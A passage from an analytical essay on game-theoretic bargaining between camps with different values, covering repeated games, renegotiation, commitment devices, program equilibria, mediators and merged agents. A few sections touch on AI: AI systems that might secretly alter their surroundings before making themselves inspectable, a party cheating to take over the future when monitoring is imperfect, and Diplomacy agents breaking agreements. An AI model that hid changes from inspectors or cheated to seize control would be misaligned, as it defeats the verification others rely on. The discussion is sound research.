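Parties may also disagree about what people will come to value after long reflection. Critch and Russell don't apply their theorem to this question, so any conclusion drawn from it here is an inference.

Suppose camps A and B are each 90% sure that a century of open debate will bring most people round to their own view. If both can recognise the result, they can make the split depend on it, as with the colour of the cake. Under the Nash bargain, the camps get payoffs of about 0.58 and 0.67. If the winner of the debate takes the whole unit, each camp expects 0.9, so both prefer to bet. But the deal fails Gilboa and colleagues' test, because no shared estimate of the odds would make both camps prefer it. On any such estimate, their chances of winning add up to at most 1, while their payoffs from the Nash bargain add up to about 1.24.

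A deal like this rewards the camp that forecasts more accurately, which may not be the camp with the better view. A camp might correctly predict that its view will spread because the view is easy to teach, or because the camp plans to spend heavily on recruitment. The debate could also end in a third view that neither camp wanted. If A had given this outcome a 5% chance and B had given it 1%, A's weight would become five times B's, even though the result doesn't support A's values.

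Critch points out that the agent in his theorem behaves as if a hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose goals are correct. He suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question, but he calls the hidden fact a fiction. The theorem also keeps each party's goals fixed. If the debate changed the losers' values, they might have little reason to reopen the deal, but any who kept their old values would be in Bob's position.

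### Agreements between worldviews

Parties can make a deal about an uncertain future without holding conflicting beliefs. The grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy considered dividing its money between "worldviews" that differ on questions such as the moral importance of animals or future generations. It asked how far it should treat these worldviews as agents with different goals that could make trades and agreements.

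In *Worldview diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, compared this approach to an agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", where people choose without knowing which position they will occupy. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he wrote that the factors that could affect how much money each worldview receives included possible "fairness agreements" between worldviews, how likely each is to be right, and how much is at stake.

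An invented example shows how an agreement of this kind could differ from the cake bet. Two worldviews have 50 units of money each, and each cares only about its own field. One field will turn out to have outstanding opportunities, where each unit produces a payoff of 3, while a unit spent in the other field produces 1. Both worldviews think each field is equally likely to be the better one. If each spends its money on its own field, it expects a payoff of 100. If they agree in advance to put all the money into the better field, each has an even chance of 300 and otherwise gets nothing, so it expects 150.

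This agreement passes Gilboa and colleagues' test because both worldviews gain in expectation on any shared estimate that gives each field more than a one in four chance of having the better opportunities. But once the opportunities appear, the losing worldview gets nothing, when it could have had 50 by spending its own money, so it has the same motive as Bob to reopen the deal. It can't leave with its share, because one organisation holds the money for both. But the people in charge can change the allocation, and they may want to if they have since become more confident in the losing worldview.

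## Which bargains last if any party may reopen them?

A worldview may accept a loss under an agreement if it expects to gain from the same agreement later. Suppose two worldviews each receive 50 new units of money every year, and chance decides each year whose field has the outstanding opportunities. The worldview whose field lacks them could take back its 50 units and spend them there. That would bring it 50 this year, but ending the agreement would reduce what it expects in each later year from 150 to 100. If it cares enough about those later years, it will keep to the agreement without being forced.

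Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if no party gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that every lasting social arrangement is self-enforcing. This includes courts and police, because judges and police officers have their own interests, and a society can't rely for long on people whose duties go against their interests.

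### Keeping a bargain for fear of losing it

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each decide whether to keep or break a bargain. Binmore uses these payoffs, with party A's listed first.

| | B keeps it | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the parties meet only once, each does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get 1, although each would get 2 if both kept it.

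If they meet again and again, each can threaten to end the cooperation. Under what Binmore calls the grim strategy, a party keeps the bargain until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later period. A party with discount factor δ gets 2/(1 − δ) in total by always keeping the bargain. If it cheats, it gets 3 now and 1 in each later period:

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 for keeping the bargain and 3 − 2δ for cheating, so keeping it is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The worldviews need the same amount of patience, because the loser gains 50 now by taking its money back but gives up 50 in each later year.

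The folk theorem extends this to other bargains. Parties that are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in this example. That includes very unequal outcomes, so the theorem does little to predict which bargain the parties will choose.

The parties also have to notice when someone cheats. If a breach stays hidden for n periods, the cheater collects 3 in each of them, and the threat works only if δⁿ is at least one half. A party will therefore cheat if it can hide the breach for 14 years at a discount factor of 0.95 per year, or for 69 years at 0.99. This kind of threat can't enforce a promise to give up some practice in a distant galaxy, where nobody can check.

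A bargain also can't last if everyone knows which period is the last. Neither party has any future cooperation to lose in that period, so both cheat. Since both will cheat then anyway, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end is less harmful, but it makes the parties act as if they were less patient. If a party's discount factor is 0.95 and it sees an even chance each year that the relationship will end, it should act as if its discount factor were 0.475, which is too low to sustain the bargain.

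Bob's bet on the colour of the cake is harder to sustain. Suppose he and Alice bet on a new cake every year, and this year's is red. If Bob grabs half of it, he gets 20 now, but Alice will never bet with him again and they will share every later cake. If he is still 90% sure that each new cake will be green, he then expects 20 a year instead of the 27 he would expect from betting, so honouring the bet is better for him only if δ is above about 0.74. If a run of red cakes lowers his confidence to 70%, a year's bet is worth only 21 to him, and honouring it is better only if δ is above 0.95. Each time Bob loses, he has to give up the cake and also has more reason to doubt that future bets are worth making. The worldviews don't have this problem, because their agreement never depended on either of them being wrong.

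### When both sides would rather forgive

The grim strategy has a weakness of its own, which *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) addresses. Once someone has cheated, the punishment gives both parties 1 in every period when they could have 2. The injured party might well propose a mutual-gain renegotiation, in which they drop the punishment and start again, and the offender would gladly accept.

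But a party that expects forgiveness has no reason to keep the bargain. It can take 3 now and go back to 2 in the next period, which is better than 2 throughout. Keeping the bargain while the other party breaks it brings 0, so neither would want to stop punishing alone, and the threat of punishment is believable unless the two can talk and stop together.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to replace the responses it prescribes, punishments included. Farrell and Maskin's weaker test covers only the situations that could arise under the agreement itself. An agreement fails this test if both parties would rather be in one such situation than in another. The grim strategy fails because both prefer the time before a breach to the time after it. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the same condition independently.

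A punishment passes the test only if it leaves the injured party at least as well off as forgiveness would. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such punishment requires the offender to keep the bargain for one period while the other party breaks it. Both then cooperate again.

| | Offender | Injured party |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the breach | 3 | 0 |
| Penalty period | 0 | 3 |
| Each later period | 2 | 2 |

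The offender gains 1 in the first period by cheating and loses 2 in the second. With a discount factor of δ, the penalty deters cheating if 2δ is at least 1. The discount factor must therefore be at least one half, the same threshold as for permanent punishment.

The offender must also be willing to accept the penalty. If it refuses and breaks the bargain again, it gets 1 this period instead of 0, but it still faces the penalty next period and gets 0 then instead of 2. It again gains 1 now and loses 2 a period later, so it accepts the penalty if δ is at least one half.

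The injured party gets 3 during the penalty and only 2 if it forgives at once, so it will insist on the penalty. No feasible outcome would be better for both parties. Compensation could work the same way, provided the offender provides it before the injured party resumes cooperation.

People behave more like this than like the grim strategy. Binmore reports that dealers in the Antwerp diamond market pass each other stones without written contracts, and shut out anyone they suspect of cheating. But people who live closely together usually punish each other mildly, because the next offender may be a friend or themselves. Anthropologists who studied hunter-gatherers found that groups first laughed at offenders, then refused to speak to them, and expelled only those who persisted.

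### Why lopsided bargains are harder to protect

A bargain rarely survives the chance that violations will be forgiven unless the parties are more patient. Farrell and Maskin credit the economist Eric van Damme with showing that the prisoner's dilemma is an exception. They explain that this result depends on a special feature of the game, which lets the injured party hold the offender to the lowest possible payoff while getting more than cooperation would bring.

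Two firms that sell the same product and compete on price don't have such a convenient penalty. Suppose they could make a total profit of 1 by agreeing on a high price. If they could never renegotiate, any division that gave each firm a positive profit would last, provided the firms were patient. When they can renegotiate, a division lasts only if each firm gets at least about 0.32.

The reason is that the injured firm will carry out a punishment only if it earns at least as much during the punishment as it did before. To earn a lot, it has to keep its price high, which lets the offender undercut it and take the customers. If the offender's share was small, the injured firm's was large, so the punishing price would have to be high, and undercutting it would bring the offender more than its old share. When firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, undercutting is less of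 a problem, and each firm needs only about a ninth.

*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof that certain conditions are enough to make a bargain safe, and repairs the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. The mistake doesn't affect the prisoner's dilemma, where a direct calculation shows that the penalty works, or Farrell and Maskin's argument that more lopsided divisions fail.

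Farrell and Maskin's weak test is passed even if both parties break the bargain in every period, because the agreement can then continue in only one way and the parties have nothing better within it to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a strong test. An agreement passes it only if it passes the weak test and there is no other agreement that also passes the weak test and that both parties would prefer. The penalty in the prisoner's dilemma passes the strong test. When firms compete on price and are very patient, no agreement passes, and Farrell and Maskin admit that the strong test may be too strict.

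These results assume that when the parties forgive a breach, the original agreement loses its force. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo, who assumed instead that any party could insist on the original terms at any time. For a class of two-party games, every outcome in the folk theorem then becomes possible again. Geir Asheim made a similar assumption and found that forgiveness can become risky. If the parties agree to skip a punishment, one of them can cheat on the new deal and then demand a return to the old one. Both had already departed from the old agreement, so nobody gets punished. A party that sees this coming won't agree to forgive. An authoritative original text could therefore make a bargain more secure, even without a court to uphold it.

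More recently, *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* modelled the talks as part of the game and found that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. But its opening describes renegotiation as a longstanding challenge for the theory, and economists haven't settled on one definition.

With three or more parties, all these tests may be too weak. Suppose A cheats C, and the agreed penalty is that A must work for both B and C for a year. A could instead offer B a permanent alliance against C. The penalty still counts as renegotiation-proof because not everyone would prefer the alliance, but B may accept it. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit larger groups. A bargain among three or more parties has to discourage side deals after a breach as well as before one.

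### Terms that move when someone would leave

So far the terms of the bargain have been fixed, and the parties have only decided whether to keep them. A party that could do better elsewhere may instead use that option to get better terms. The economists Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall studied this kind of renegotiation in 1988 for wage contracts that either the employer or the worker could abandon, as did Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, for people who insure each other against bad luck.

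Suppose that each year one of two camps, chosen at random with even odds, receives one unit of resources and the other receives nothing. Each camp's payoff is the square root of what it consumes so, as with the two powers, each averages 0.5 a year alone or gets a sure 0.71 a year by sharing equally. But whichever camp receives the unit this year could keep it all and leave the arrangement for good.

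With a discount factor of 0.9, this year counts for a tenth of a camp's total and all later years together count for nine tenths. A lucky camp that leaves gets 1 this year and averages 0.5 afterwards, so leaving is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Each camp will stay for any fixed share that gives it a payoff of at least 0.55, which requires about 30% of the unit. Any fixed division that gives each camp between 30% and 70% can therefore last forever.

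Now suppose B bargained hard and A starts with only 20%. As long as B keeps getting the unit, A's share stays at 20%, because A would have nothing to leave with. The first time A gets the unit, it would rather leave than continue with 20%, so B has to raise A's share to 30%. B has no reason to offer more, and the share never needs to change again.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the lucky camp would leave an equal split, because leaving is worth 0.75 to it and staying only 0.71. The most sharing the camps can sustain is for the lucky one to keep 64% and hand over 36%. That is worth 0.8 to the lucky camp and 0.6 to the unlucky one, an average of 0.7. The shares swap when the luck changes sides. This fits Kocherlakota's general finding that sufficiently patient parties end up sharing their risks fully, while less patient ones never do.

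In these models, the terms change when a party could do better by leaving. In the original bargain, camp A came to want half of the unit instead of a third, but it would have got nothing by leaving, so B could ignore the demand. If A had kept its old values but found a way to secure half on its own, B would have had to match that. Such a bargain may hold for centuries while the parties' values change, then shift within a year if an invention lets one of them do better by leaving.

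These contracts rely on the threat of permanent exclusion, which has the same weakness as the grim strategy. After a lucky camp leaves, both camps would gain by resuming the bargain. The threat works only if the camp that stayed can expect better terms from holding out, perhaps because the other must hand over part of its windfall before sharing resumes.

### Choosing behind a veil

Enforcement also affects which bargain the parties choose. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what rules people behind a veil of ignorance would choose for their society.

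Suppose two camps can choose between two arrangements. In the first, a fair coin decides which camp gets 10 and which gets 2. In the second, each camp gets 5. Harsanyi reasoned that people who are equally likely to end up in any position will choose the arrangement with the highest average payoff. Each camp expects 6 from the first arrangement and 5 from the second, so they choose the first. If someone enforces the result, the bargain lasts.

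But suppose the loser can demand a new toss. The camp that got 2 will demand one, because a new toss is worth 6 to it on average. If it wins, the other camp will make the same demand. Neither can count on keeping the 10, and both can work this out before the first toss. Only the even split of 5 each lasts, because neither camp gains by reopening it when any new talks would lead to the same split.

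This is a simplified version of an argument Binmore has made for decades. In *Social Contract I*, Binmore (1989) asked why anyone should regard people as committed to a deal they only imagined making. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) complains that Harsanyi and Rawls both assume this commitment, Harsanyi through what he called moral commitment and Rawls through a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore thinks both are wishful thinking. He points out that when people play the prisoner's dilemma for money in laboratories, nearly all of them end up breaking the bargain after about ten rounds.

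He concludes that an enforced bargain behind the veil will be utilitarian, and one without any outside enforcement will be egalitarian. In his formulas, x is a party's payoff, s is what it gets if nothing changes, and w is a weight that the society gives it. The utilitarian bargain makes

x_A/w_A + x_B/w_B

as large as possible. The egalitarian bargain divides the gains in proportion to the weights, so that

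(x_A − s_A)/w_A = (x_B − s_B)/w_B.

Suppose camps A and B have equal weights, both get zero without a deal, and one point of payoff means the same to both. A's payoff is again the square root of its share. The utilitarian bargain then gives A a quarter of the unit, with payoffs of 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The egalitarian bargain gives A about 38%, and both payoffs are about 0.62. The Nash bargain falls between them, giving A a third. A would therefore have good reason to prefer a world without an enforcer, at least while the camps were choosing their terms.

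Rawls also ended up favouring the worst-off, but he did so by arguing that people behind the veil would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Binmore says that this abandons standard decision theory, which would have led Rawls to Harsanyi's conclusion. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to one assumption of that theory, continuity. Continuity implies that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is as good to them as B. Daskal argues that this is the most natural assumption for a follower of Rawls to reject, but that rejecting it still doesn't justify Rawls's principle.

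Binmore's argument avoids this dispute, but it only works if the loser can call for a new draw. If the camp with 10 can refuse, the other may be left with 2. The folk theorem allows this too, as long as the loser would get less than 2 by fighting. So Binmore's argument shows that people can't use a draw to settle on an unequal bargain if the losers are free to reject the draw, but it doesn't show that unequal bargains always collapse.

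The camps may also do better than 5 and 5 by taking turns with the 10 and the 2, for an average of 6 each. Suppose that refusing a turn with the 2 would return both camps to 5 and 5. A camp would then accept its turn if its discount factor were at least 0.6. Binmore gives the similar example of a couple who go to boxing and ballet on alternate days. The camps can't take turns on a decision that they can make only once.

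Binmore presents his theory as explaining how human fairness evolved, and cites experiments in which people divide gains in proportion to each person's perceived worth. He also says that our sense of fairness evolved for small matters such as sharing food, not for running a state. A bargain over the long-run future is much further from those origins. He expects a society's weights to drift until the egalitarian bargain gives the same result as the Nash bargain, so that the fair division is the one hard bargaining would have produced anyway. For A and B, this would make B's weight about 15% higher than A's.

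### A truce or a settlement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished two ways in which people who disagree deeply might live under shared rules. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the rules only because breaking them wouldn't benefit it, as two states might keep a treaty. Either side would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules as right for reasons found in its own moral or religious view, which the other side need not share.

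His test was to ask what would happen if one side became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might have tolerated each other while neither could win, but both believed that a ruler should suppress false religion, so toleration would have ended once either side was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, the side that grows stronger continues to support the rules.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough picture of the difference. Suppose A grows stronger, so that open conflict brings it 1.8 a period instead of 1. Under the grim strategy, A now keeps the bargain only if its discount factor is at least 0.83. If conflict brings it 2.5, A would rather fight than cooperate, however patient it is. Even then, if A's own values count every period of breach as a loss of 1.5, cheating brings A only 1.5 and conflict only 1, so A keeps the bargain, which brings 2, without any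 threat.

Binmore would ask where that loss of 1.5 comes from, since it assumes a kind of commitment he refuses to take for granted. Rawls thought such commitment could develop over time. People might accept rules at first only to avoid a war, then come to value them as they see that the rules work and others keep them. This is a hopeful conjecture, and it is hard to know whether it would hold for parties with very different values, or for parties who reflected at length before they signed.

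Support of this kind protects the bargain when power shifts, but a camp may lose its reasons for supporting the rules if its values change enough. A truce can survive such a change, provided that each side still prefers it to a fight.

The main objection is that a consensus may not be available where parties most need one. Rawls expected it only among what he called reasonable views, whose holders already accept that people who disagree should live together on fair terms. Some parties to a value bargain would not qualify. Two believers who each care only about worship of their own god have no reason of their own to support the other's share, and people who want a practice to end everywhere have no reason to approve of rules that let it continue. The philosopher John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that a modus vivendi is a worthwhile aim in itself, since people can want peace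 for many reasons without agreeing about justice.

Parties that can reopen a bargain may still reach a truce, but its terms will change as the balance of power changes. A camp that expects to grow weaker has the most to lose from this, so it might give up a lot today for a promise that its stronger rival could never take back.

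## Can the parties bind themselves in advance?

A promise that can never be taken back needs a commitment device, which is anything that makes breaking the promise impossible or not worthwhile. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives everyday examples, such as a shop's money-back guarantee and a lawyer hired because she never compromises.

Binding yourself helps little if the other side stays free. In Binmore's prisoner's dilemma, parties A and B each get 2 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both break it. If only A binds itself to keep the bargain, B will break it, which gives B 3 and A 0. A therefore wants to bind itself only if B does too.

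Promises that depend on the other party's action can be circular. If both parties promise to do whatever the other does, their promises are consistent with both keeping the bargain and with both breaking it. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment instead of its action.

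### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each party submits a computer program that chooses for it and can read the other program's text. A's program keeps the bargain if B's program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise breaks the bargain. Both parties get 2 if B submits a copy, but B gets at most 1 if it submits anything else. Neither party can gain by changing its program when both submit this one, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

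Programs could protect a decision that the parties make only once, because this approach doesn't require the parties to meet again or care about the future. The threat of ending cooperation can't protect such a decision.

Tennenholtz proves that programs can also protect many other outcomes, with any number of parties. The outcome must be one the parties can reach by acting independently, and it must give each party at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Each program contains the agreed actions and a punishment for every party. If one party submits a different program, the other programs carry out that party's punishment.

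Committing through programs gives little protection against groups that deviate together. Tennenholtz's program checks the parties in order and punishes the first one whose program differs. If parties 1 and 2 both change their programs, the rest punish only party 1, and they may need party 2's help to do it. In Treutlein's first example, party 3 cannot punish the other two, so they can still leave the Nash bargain.

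Exact copying is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one party writes its program in C++ and the other in Python, the programs will break the bargain.

A better program would look at what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will keep the bargain with it. It keeps the bargain if it finds a proof and breaks it otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program, because a sound proof system can't prove that the other program will keep the bargain when it won't.

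When the program meets a copy of itself, both keep the bargain if they search far enough for a proof, even though each seems to wait for the other. If there is a short enough proof that both will keep the bargain, both programs will find it and keep the bargain. The proof system can prove this "if" statement. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that a system able to prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The result for the two programs follows from a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

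*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program keeps the bargain with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and does what that program would do against it. When the program meets a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but each has a 5% chance of stopping and keeping the bargain. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, and every program along it keeps the bargain. A party that always breaks the bargain gets a payoff of 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.1. It would get 2 by keeping the bargain.

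With three parties, every simulation may have to run two other programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the simulations then multiply faster than they stop. If each has a 5% chance of stopping without running the other programs, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average. Even with two parties, Oesterheld's programs sustain fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's.

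### Committing to a coin toss

Some bargains require the parties to randomise together. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two parties want something they can't divide, and each can fight for it or give way.

| | B fights | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If a fair coin decides which party gives way, each has an expected payoff of 5. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other, so they cannot share a coin. If each fights with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3.125.

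Kalai and colleagues let each party choose a device that names a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, the parties add their numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Here, A gets the prize if the result is below a half, and B gets it otherwise. If either party picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the devices name different plans, both parties fall back to fighting, and each gets 2.

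Binmore objected that the loser of such a draw would demand another. Here the devices act on the result, so the loser has no chance to object. This works well when nothing more is needed after the devices have acted. But if the winner needs the loser to leave the prize alone for centuries, the devices have to keep working that long.

The commitment folk theorem shows that, in any two-party game with finitely many actions, devices like these can bring about every outcome that gives each party at least the payoff the other could hold it down to, including outcomes that depend on a joint random draw. Each party remains free to play the original game without a device. Kalai and colleagues say the method extends to more than two parties if those who punish a breach can coordinate, but the result still covers only breaches by one party at a time.

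The theorem allows so many bargains that it can't predict which one the parties will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the two to sign the same contract if they can talk first. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) have the parties commit one after another in a fixed order. They found an order that leads two parties to a Pareto optimal outcome whatever their payoffs, but proved an impossibility result for four or more.

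The parties may also hide what they want, as when camp A pretends to mind a practice that no longer bothers it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that disclose a party's private information only under agreed conditions. In some of its examples, the parties can reach an efficient bargain with these devices but not if they can only disclose information unconditionally.

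### How much the parties can see

Human institutions and AI systems may be much harder to read than a short program. Suppose A's program detects a cheat with probability t and otherwise treats it as a copy. A cheat then gets 3 − 2t on average, so cheating is better than cooperating if t is below one half. If an undetected cheat got 10 instead of 3, cheating would be better unless A's program detected at least eight cheats out of nine. A party that could take over most of the future by cheating has even more to gain, so the others would need to be almost certain of catching it.

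Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time. The simulations used simple programs, so they support the theory but don't show whether real AI systems could inspect each other well enough to cooperate.

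Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems could bind themselves in advance. AI systems that emerge from training in complex environments may be as opaque as human brains, and more different from one another than people are. Biologists still can't explain most of the behavior of the worm *C. elegans* from the connections between its 302 neurons. An AI could redesign itself to be easier to understand, but it might secretly change something in its surroundings first.

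Leskelä suggests that early AI systems might be bad at making commitments even if they surpass people in other ways, and that later systems might become good at it after redesigning themselves. Commitment would then be hardest at the start, when the parties may be negotiating their most important bargains.

Parties that can't inspect each other might still make an agreement through a third party they both trust. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a standard formula for dividing the gains from cooperation that gives more to parties who connect others. A camp that everyone trusts could therefore expect a larger share of the bargain, whatever its values.

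### A mediator that nobody has to use

The parties could also let someone they all trust act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that plays for the parties who ask it to, according to rules it announces beforehand. The mediator can't force anyone to take part.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that it will keep the bargain for both parties if both sign up. If only one signs up, it will break the bargain on that party's behalf. When both sign up, both get 2. A party that stays out gets at most 1, so neither gains by staying out alone. They can't both gain by leaving together either, since no outcome gives both of them more than 2. Signing up is therefore a strong mediated equilibrium, which means that no group can make all its members better off by changing what they do.

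Threats against groups that leave can be more believable when a mediator makes them. Outsiders might not want to hurt a group once it has left, but a mediator that has already promised to do so has no choice.

In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz considers symmetric games, in which swapping any two parties changes nothing except their names. If the core of such a game is not empty, the game has a strong mediated equilibrium that gives the parties the highest possible total payoff.

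A weaker guarantee covers games in which only small groups can organise. If groups have at most k members, a symmetric game has a suitable equilibrium whenever k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of parties. A mediator can therefore protect any even number of parties against pairs, and any multiple of 120 parties against groups of up to five. For other numbers of parties, a suitable equilibrium may or may not exist.

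A mediator can't help three camps that divide a fixed amount by majority vote. Whatever the division, some pair of camps can gain by leaving the mediator and voting itself the whole amount, so no division is stable (the core is empty).

Unequal parties also cause trouble. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, study players who each want to run a job quickly on one of several machines. In one example, ten players would all choose the same machine and overcrowd it, giving each a delay of 1. If one of them used the other machine, that player's delay would be slightly more than 1 and the rest would have none. A mediator can pick this player at random. If anyone refuses to sign up, the mediator sends all the others to the crowded machine, so the refuser's delay is at least 1. Players who sign up each have an expected delay of only a little over 0.1.

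When all the jobs are the same size, a mediator can always achieve the lowest total cost. With two jobs of different sizes, and a delay on each machine that rises in proportion to its load, even the best mediated equilibrium can have a total cost about 21% above the minimum. For other kinds of delay, a mediator may do no better than the players could without one. Camps in a value bargain are also likely to differ in size and ability. A mediator acting for Treutlein's party 3 could not punish the other two parties for leaving.

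Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that can only promise payments. Suppose two firms choose between a fast supplier and a slow one. A firm gets 6 from the fast supplier or 4 from the slow one, but half as much if both firms choose the same supplier. The mediator promises firm 1 an extra 10 if both pick the fast supplier, and firm 2 an extra 10 if both pick the slow one. Firm 1 now does better with the fast supplier whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 does better with the slow one whatever firm 1 does. They therefore choose different suppliers, and the mediator pays nothing. In general, a mediator can select any outcome that no single party would abandon, without paying anything. This could help parties settle on one bargain out of many, but it also lets the mediator decide which party gets the better deal.

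### Becoming one party

Parties that use a mediator keep separate goals, so they may later want to take back control. They could instead merge. Leskelä credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer, with the idea that AI systems whose goals have a compact mathematical form could ally reliably by combining those goals. The parties might build one new agent together and give it all their resources. Some writers call such a deal a value handshake.

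If the camps have the same beliefs, the new agent can use the fixed weights that lead to the Nash bargain, about 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B. Once the camps have handed over everything they own, neither can take its share and leave.

Fixed weights can produce surprising results if circumstances change. If the available resources double to two units, the merged agent will still give A a third of a unit and B all the growth, because any more for A would add less to the weighted sum than the same amount given to B. A fresh Nash bargain over two units would give A two thirds of a unit. If the camps had expected the growth, they could have chosen weights of about 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B to get that result.

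Merging also prevents changes that both camps would want. If A's members stopped minding the practice that B gave up, separate camps could agree to end the ban. A merged agent whose goal still includes A's old dislike of the practice would keep enforcing it. The camps could tell the agent to follow whatever their members come to value, but each would then have a reason to influence those values.

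The camps also have to verify each other's goals before they merge. If A lies about its payoffs to get a larger share, B might discover the lie only after handing over its resources.

### Threats that someone has to carry out

Commitment devices can make threats believable as well as promises. Suppose Alice, in Forethought's example, demands 20 units from Bob and threatens to mistreat animals if he refuses. She would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, which would be as bad for Bob as losing 50. If she has no commitment device, Bob can refuse, because she would only lose by carrying out the threat. If a device will carry it out automatically, Bob is better off giving her the 20 units.

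Bob could protect himself by showing Alice, before she commits to a threat, that he has committed never to pay. A threat would then cost her 1 unit and bring her nothing. But if each commits without knowing what the other has done, the device carries out the threat, and Bob loses the equivalent of 50. Leskelä warns that such an outcome could destroy a great deal of value by almost any party's standards.

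The folk theorems do not protect Bob, because a party willing to do harm can force its victim's payoff far below what the victim would get if left alone. Devices that could keep a fair bargain in place could also keep Bob paying Alice forever.

### Committing before thinking

Camps that don't want to harm each other also gain by committing first. If A irrevocably demands 80% of what they are dividing and B finds out, B can take 20% or get nothing. B would have done better to make its own demand first or to avoid learning of A's.

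The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. Each party has a reason to commit as early as possible, when it has thought least about the consequences. Suppose each party can demand 40% or 60%, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100%. A demand for 40% always succeeds. A demand for 60% succeeds only if the other party demands 40%, so it yields more on average if the chance of that is above two thirds. If each party is 70% confident that the other will demand 40%, both demand 60% and get nothing.

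A race to commit would be especially harmful to value bargains because it would push the parties to fix their demands before they had reflected on what they want. The arborist and the baker might each commit to demanding the whole orange before finding out that they want different parts of it.

### Programs that agree to renegotiate

In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proposed programs that each make a demand but also list outcomes they would accept instead if the demands turned out to be incompatible. If both programs have such lists and the lists overlap, the programs switch to an outcome on both lists that is better for both parties than letting the demands clash.

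For example, suppose one plan gives A 10 and B 2, another gives A 2 and B 10, and both camps get 0 if they insist on different plans. Under the researchers' assumptions, each camp prefers a program that will renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto optimal outcome. That payoff is 2 here, so both camps can count on at least 2 even if their demands clash. They don't have to agree beforehand on which replacement is fair. The assumptions are roughly that neither camp expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

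Renegotiation limits the damage from a clash but doesn't settle the division. If it gives each camp 2, both do worse than with a coin toss between the plans, which would give each 6 on average. Renegotiation may also encourage tougher demands. A camp that gives in gets 2, so if a clash also leads to 2, the camp loses nothing by holding out for 10. Forgiveness after a broken bargain has the same drawback.

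The guarantee also doesn't help camps that are dividing a fixed amount between them. Giving everything to B is Pareto optimal, so A's lowest Pareto-optimal payoff is zero. The method also requires both programs to be willing to renegotiate, which a camp in a hurry to commit may not have thought of.

### Experiments with AI agents

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind tested whether AI agents benefit from making agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which players plan moves together but can break their word. Agents that could agree on joint plans did better than agents that couldn't. Agents that broke their agreements had an advantage over trusting ones, but it was much smaller when other agents punished them. The agents were not language models. They also couldn't read each other's programs, so the study is evidence that punishing a breach helps, but not that agents can bind themselves in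 advance.

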